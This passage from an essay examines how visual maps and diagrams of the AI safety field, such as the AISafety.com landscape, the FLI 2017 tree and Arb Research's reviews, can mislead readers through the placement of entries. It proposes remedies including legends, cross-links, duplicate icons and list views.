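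A face is an area enclosed by lines, and the space outside the drawing counts as one too. Each face has at least three lines around it, and each line has a face on both sides, so three times the number of faces can't be more than twice the number of lines. Combining this with the formula gives the maximum for n regions, where n is at least 3:

lines ≤ 3n − 6

The map at AISafety.com has 16 areas. If each is a single connected piece, at most 3 × 16 − 6 = 42 of the 120 pairs of areas can share a border. At least 78 pairs must be separated, however the map is drawn. The table compares this with other arrangements.

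| Arrangement | Items | All pairs | Most pairs that can be neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of branches | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Connected regions | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Single-column list | 16 | 120 | 15 |
| Ring of branches | 16 | 120 | 16 |
| Connected regions | 16 | 120 | 42 |

Even five regions on a map can't all border one another. For example, governance, advocacy, funding, strategy and forecasting are plausibly all related to each other, but an artist would have to separate at least one pair.

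The lack of a border between two areas is therefore very weak evidence that they are unrelated. A shared border could be informative if the mapmaker drew borders only between closely related areas and told readers so. The mapmaker could also get around the limit by drawing one area in two separate pieces, but readers might then mistake the pieces for different subjects.

### Interpretability in 2017 and 2025

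An entry's level on a tree is an unreliable sign of its importance. For example, two mapmakers put interpretability research in very different places.

The Future of Life Institute's 2017 tree puts Interpretability of Blackboxes under Control, in a run of labels after Monitoring that also includes Transparency of Whiteboxes, Transparent Reinforcement Learners and Adversarial Transparency. Only these four of the tree's 223 topics mention interpretability or transparency in their labels, so someone who looked only at the five main branches wouldn't see the subject.

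Arb Research's 2025 review lists work on reverse-engineering models under white-box safety, one of its main sections. A reader comparing the two trees might conclude that interpretability grew from a minor technique for supervising machines into a major part of the field over eight years.

That is at least partly true, since researchers now have large language models to examine, and Arb estimates that dozens of researchers work on pragmatic interpretability alone. But the trees would have differed even if the amount of research had stayed the same. Mallah put interpretability under Control, which suggests that he classified it by what an operator could use it for, while Arb's team classified it by how much of the model researchers look at. If Mallah had first divided the work by whether it looks inside a system, interpretability could have been near the center of his tree in 2017.

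The move within Arb's own reviews is easier to explain, because the subject was already in a main section in 2023 and 2024 and mostly got a new heading in 2025. The team writes in *Methodology* that it changed the main division "to accommodate shifts in the domain", but it could have accommodated the same shifts in other ways.

An entry can also reach the top level for other reasons. Arb's team gave evaluations a main section because there were so many of them. It also added a section for the work of AI labs, defined by who did the research. Two entries at the same level may therefore differ in size, and the team may have chosen them for different reasons.

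Matching the trees by their wording can also mislead readers. In Mallah's label, "blackboxes" are the systems that need interpreting, while Arb's team uses "white-box" for research that looks inside a model. Readers could easily look for the 2025 successor to Interpretability of Blackboxes under black-box safety.

To distinguish growth in the field from a change of categories, someone would have to sort the old and new papers into the same categories. Mallah's references and Arb's list of links provide the papers to sort. If interpretability made up 3 percent of the first collection and 15 percent of the second, that would be good evidence of growth, wherever interpretability appears on either tree. It wouldn't be conclusive, because Mallah and Arb's team searched in different ways.

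### Diagrams that explain their positions

Some mapmakers tell readers which aspects of an entry's position matter. One forum writer, who wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for other charities, compared nonprofits on a chart with four quadrants. The chart separates "guarding" from "robustness". Guarding means developing checks so that companies can build or release AI models only when it is safe, and includes testing models and campaigning for regulation. Robustness means developing techniques that would help models pass those checks or operate safely without them. The writer also separated organizations whose plans focus on superintelligent systems from the rest.

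The writer explained that an organization's quadrant has meaning, as does being on the boundary between two quadrants, but its place within a quadrant does not. If two names appear side by side in a corner, readers can conclude only that the organizations share a quadrant.

Even with a clear rule, organizations can be hard to classify. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at Berkeley, does work that could plausibly go in all four quadrants. The writer placed Redwood Research, GovAI and the think tank RAND only for particular agendas named on the chart, so their positions don't describe the whole organizations. The writer also warned that readers with different beliefs might see no difference between the left and right halves.

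The chart classes Redwood as focused on present kinds of AI. Further down, however, the writer includes it in a list of 13 nonprofits working on robustness for superintelligent systems, because it has published several accounts of how its work might help there. A donor looking for that kind of work would miss Redwood by relying on the chart alone.

Arb's team also uses a grid, a three-by-three one by Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI governance and alignment. The team places each agenda by its research approach and how optimistic its assumptions are, so agendas in the same cell should be similar in both respects, but the team calls its placements best guesses. The head of the small theory group who told the team that they had the wrong target case was in effect asking them to move the group to another cell.

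Other diagrams use position to show sequence. A group of people with experience in AI governance drew one that arranges 17 activities by how they influence the development of AI. Suppose a researcher at a think tank finds that companies should test their models for some danger before releasing them. The steps along the main route are roughly these:

1. The think tank turns the finding into a policy recommendation.
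2. Advocates take it to lawmakers, who pass a law.
3. Regulators write more detailed requirements, and a standards body may specify the tests.
4. Compliance staff at a company work out what the rules mean for it, and the managers adjust their plans.
5. Quality assurance staff change their checks, and the developers run the new tests.
6. Inspectors examine the company's records.

A few years later, someone may evaluate the policy and use the results to recommend a new one, so the route can return to its start.

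On this diagram, a lobbyist is next to a lawmaker because one tries to influence the other, though they do very different jobs. The positions follow a sensible rule, but neighbors aren't especially similar.

Distance along the route doesn't measure the strength of influence either. The makers point out that people far from the laboratory sometimes affect developers directly, for example when a software engineer reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI.

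One commenter thought the diagram underrated the media. The diagram includes public relations staff who try to influence journalists, but journalists also have their own aims and can put a subject on the political agenda through an investigation. The commenter mentioned Rupert Murdoch's influence in several countries and Al Gore's film about climate change. One of the diagram's makers replied that they had left these people out because they hadn't seen them influence AI governance much. The maker thought the scandals over Facebook's use of data had changed policymakers' minds about AI only because lobbyists and advisers kept bringing the scandals up.

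This is a reasonable reply for a diagram based on experience, but the diagram doesn't show that the omission was a judgment about importance. The makers also left out military governance and trade in computer chips, among other subjects, partly because they didn't know enough about them, and readers can't tell the two kinds of omission apart.

The order of the steps has some independent support. Another forum user had spent 30 minutes on a diagram of how research on existential risk becomes policy, and one of the makers found that the steps the two diagrams had in common matched almost exactly. That maker hadn't seen the other diagram before, but wasn't sure whether their co-author had. Two people drawing an illustrated landscape of AI safety would probably agree on many of the areas, but there is no reason to expect them to put the same areas next to each other.

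A sequence also hides the different roles one activity can have. Another commenter regrouped the 17 activities under broader headings, and public relations ended up in five places. Companies use it to learn how the public would react, decide their policies, lobby governments, persuade other companies and carry out their communications plans. The commenter's version is more complete but would be much harder to draw as a route.

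A relative newcomer to the field drew a map of tasks, including work people should be doing but may not be, and hoped readers would use it to find bottlenecks.

An entry on a map of organizations shows that somebody is working on something, so a neglected task doesn't appear. A map of needed work includes the neglected task and shows which other tasks it connects to, but a reader still needs a directory to find out whether anyone is doing it. The maker hadn't tried to identify bottlenecks and described the map as probably incomplete, so a missing task may only mean that the maker hadn't thought of it.

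### The case for pictures without a spatial rule

In the landscape at AISafety.com, the area that contains an entry shows what kind of entry it is. In this respect it resembles the quadrant chart, but with 16 compartments instead of four. Being in the graveyard also has a definite meaning. There is no known rule for an entry's position within an area or for how the areas are arranged.

A mapmaker may have good reasons not to give each entry's exact position a meaning. To do so, the team would need to decide how similar 300 or so entries are to each other and revise its answers whenever one of them changed focus. Most visitors wouldn't benefit from the extra work. Someone who wants to know what kinds of organization exist can learn it from the map's areas in a minute or two, without reading the descriptions.

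A picture may also be easier to remember. A visitor who has forgotten a funder's name may still remember that it was near the top of the funding area, next to a bridge. This works even if the funder is unrelated to its neighbors, as long as the artist doesn't keep moving it. A named landmark, like the first map's "Resource Rock", is easier to recall than a row in a spreadsheet. But nobody seems to have measured whether visitors remember more from these maps than from a list.

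Readers may also draw conclusions from an entry's position in a list, such as that the first card in a category is the most important. In an alphabetical list, 80,000 Hours might come first because its name begins with a digit. Neighbors in a list are no more likely to be related than neighbors in a drawing, and most related entries will be far apart. A list of 312 cards has only 311 pairs of neighbors, out of 48,516 possible pairs.

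An alphabetical list is probably less likely than a drawn map to mislead people, because everyone knows how the alphabet works. Nobody assumes that two people are friends because their names are next to each other in a phone book. Readers can also re-sort many lists, which puts different entries next to each other. A drawn map's layout is fixed, and its readers usually haven't been told how the entries were placed.

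### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is a legend. The team at AISafety.com could write next to its map, "Each area is a type of work. Positions within an area have no meaning." This would be worth doing, but it might not fully work. In the second experiment by Montello and colleagues, students' reports of how much they had considered distance were almost unrelated to how strongly distance predicted their ratings. People who don't notice that distance is affecting their judgment may find it hard to ignore. People could also easily leave out the legend when they copy the map into a slide or forum post.

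Cross-links have better experimental support, because students who saw lines went by them rather than by distance. A line between two entries on opposite sides of a map should therefore do a lot to correct the impression that they are unrelated. But the line doesn't show how the entries are related unless the mapmaker labels it, as Mallah did.

Lines also take up space. The limit for borders applies to them too, so a mapmaker can draw at most 42 lines between 16 points without any crossing. With lines between 312 entries, the map would soon be unreadable. It would be better to show an entry's lines only when a reader clicks on it. Somebody would still have to decide which entries are related and keep those decisions up to date, which could easily be more work than checking the entries.

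When an entry belongs in two areas, showing it in both is a good solution. On AISafety.com's map, a visitor who explored only governance would then find the Future of Life Institute. Showing every entry in each area it belonged to in March 2026 would add 67 icons, for a total of 379. That is about a fifth more, which might be manageable on a large drawing.

The disadvantage is that a repeated entry can look like two organizations. Using the same icon for each copy would help, and so would highlighting all the copies when someone clicks on one. A reader would then see that funding and advocacy had an organization in common, even if the two areas were still at opposite ends of the map.

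A list view removes misleading distances. The cards below the drawing at AISafety.com are one example, and they can show an entry under several categories without extra artwork.

But a newcomer may explore the landscape, form an impression of who works with whom, and leave without reading the list's cards. Even if she read them, she couldn't check that impression, because they don't show which organizations collaborate. A legend is therefore still useful on a site that has a list, and it should be on the drawing itself.

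The team could run a small study to find out how much of this is necessary. It could make two versions of the landscape that differ only in where entries appear within their areas, and show each version to about 50 people who are new to the field. Each person would then guess which pairs of organizations work together. If the guesses differed between versions, the positions would be misleading people, and the team could repeat the test with a legend to see whether it helped.
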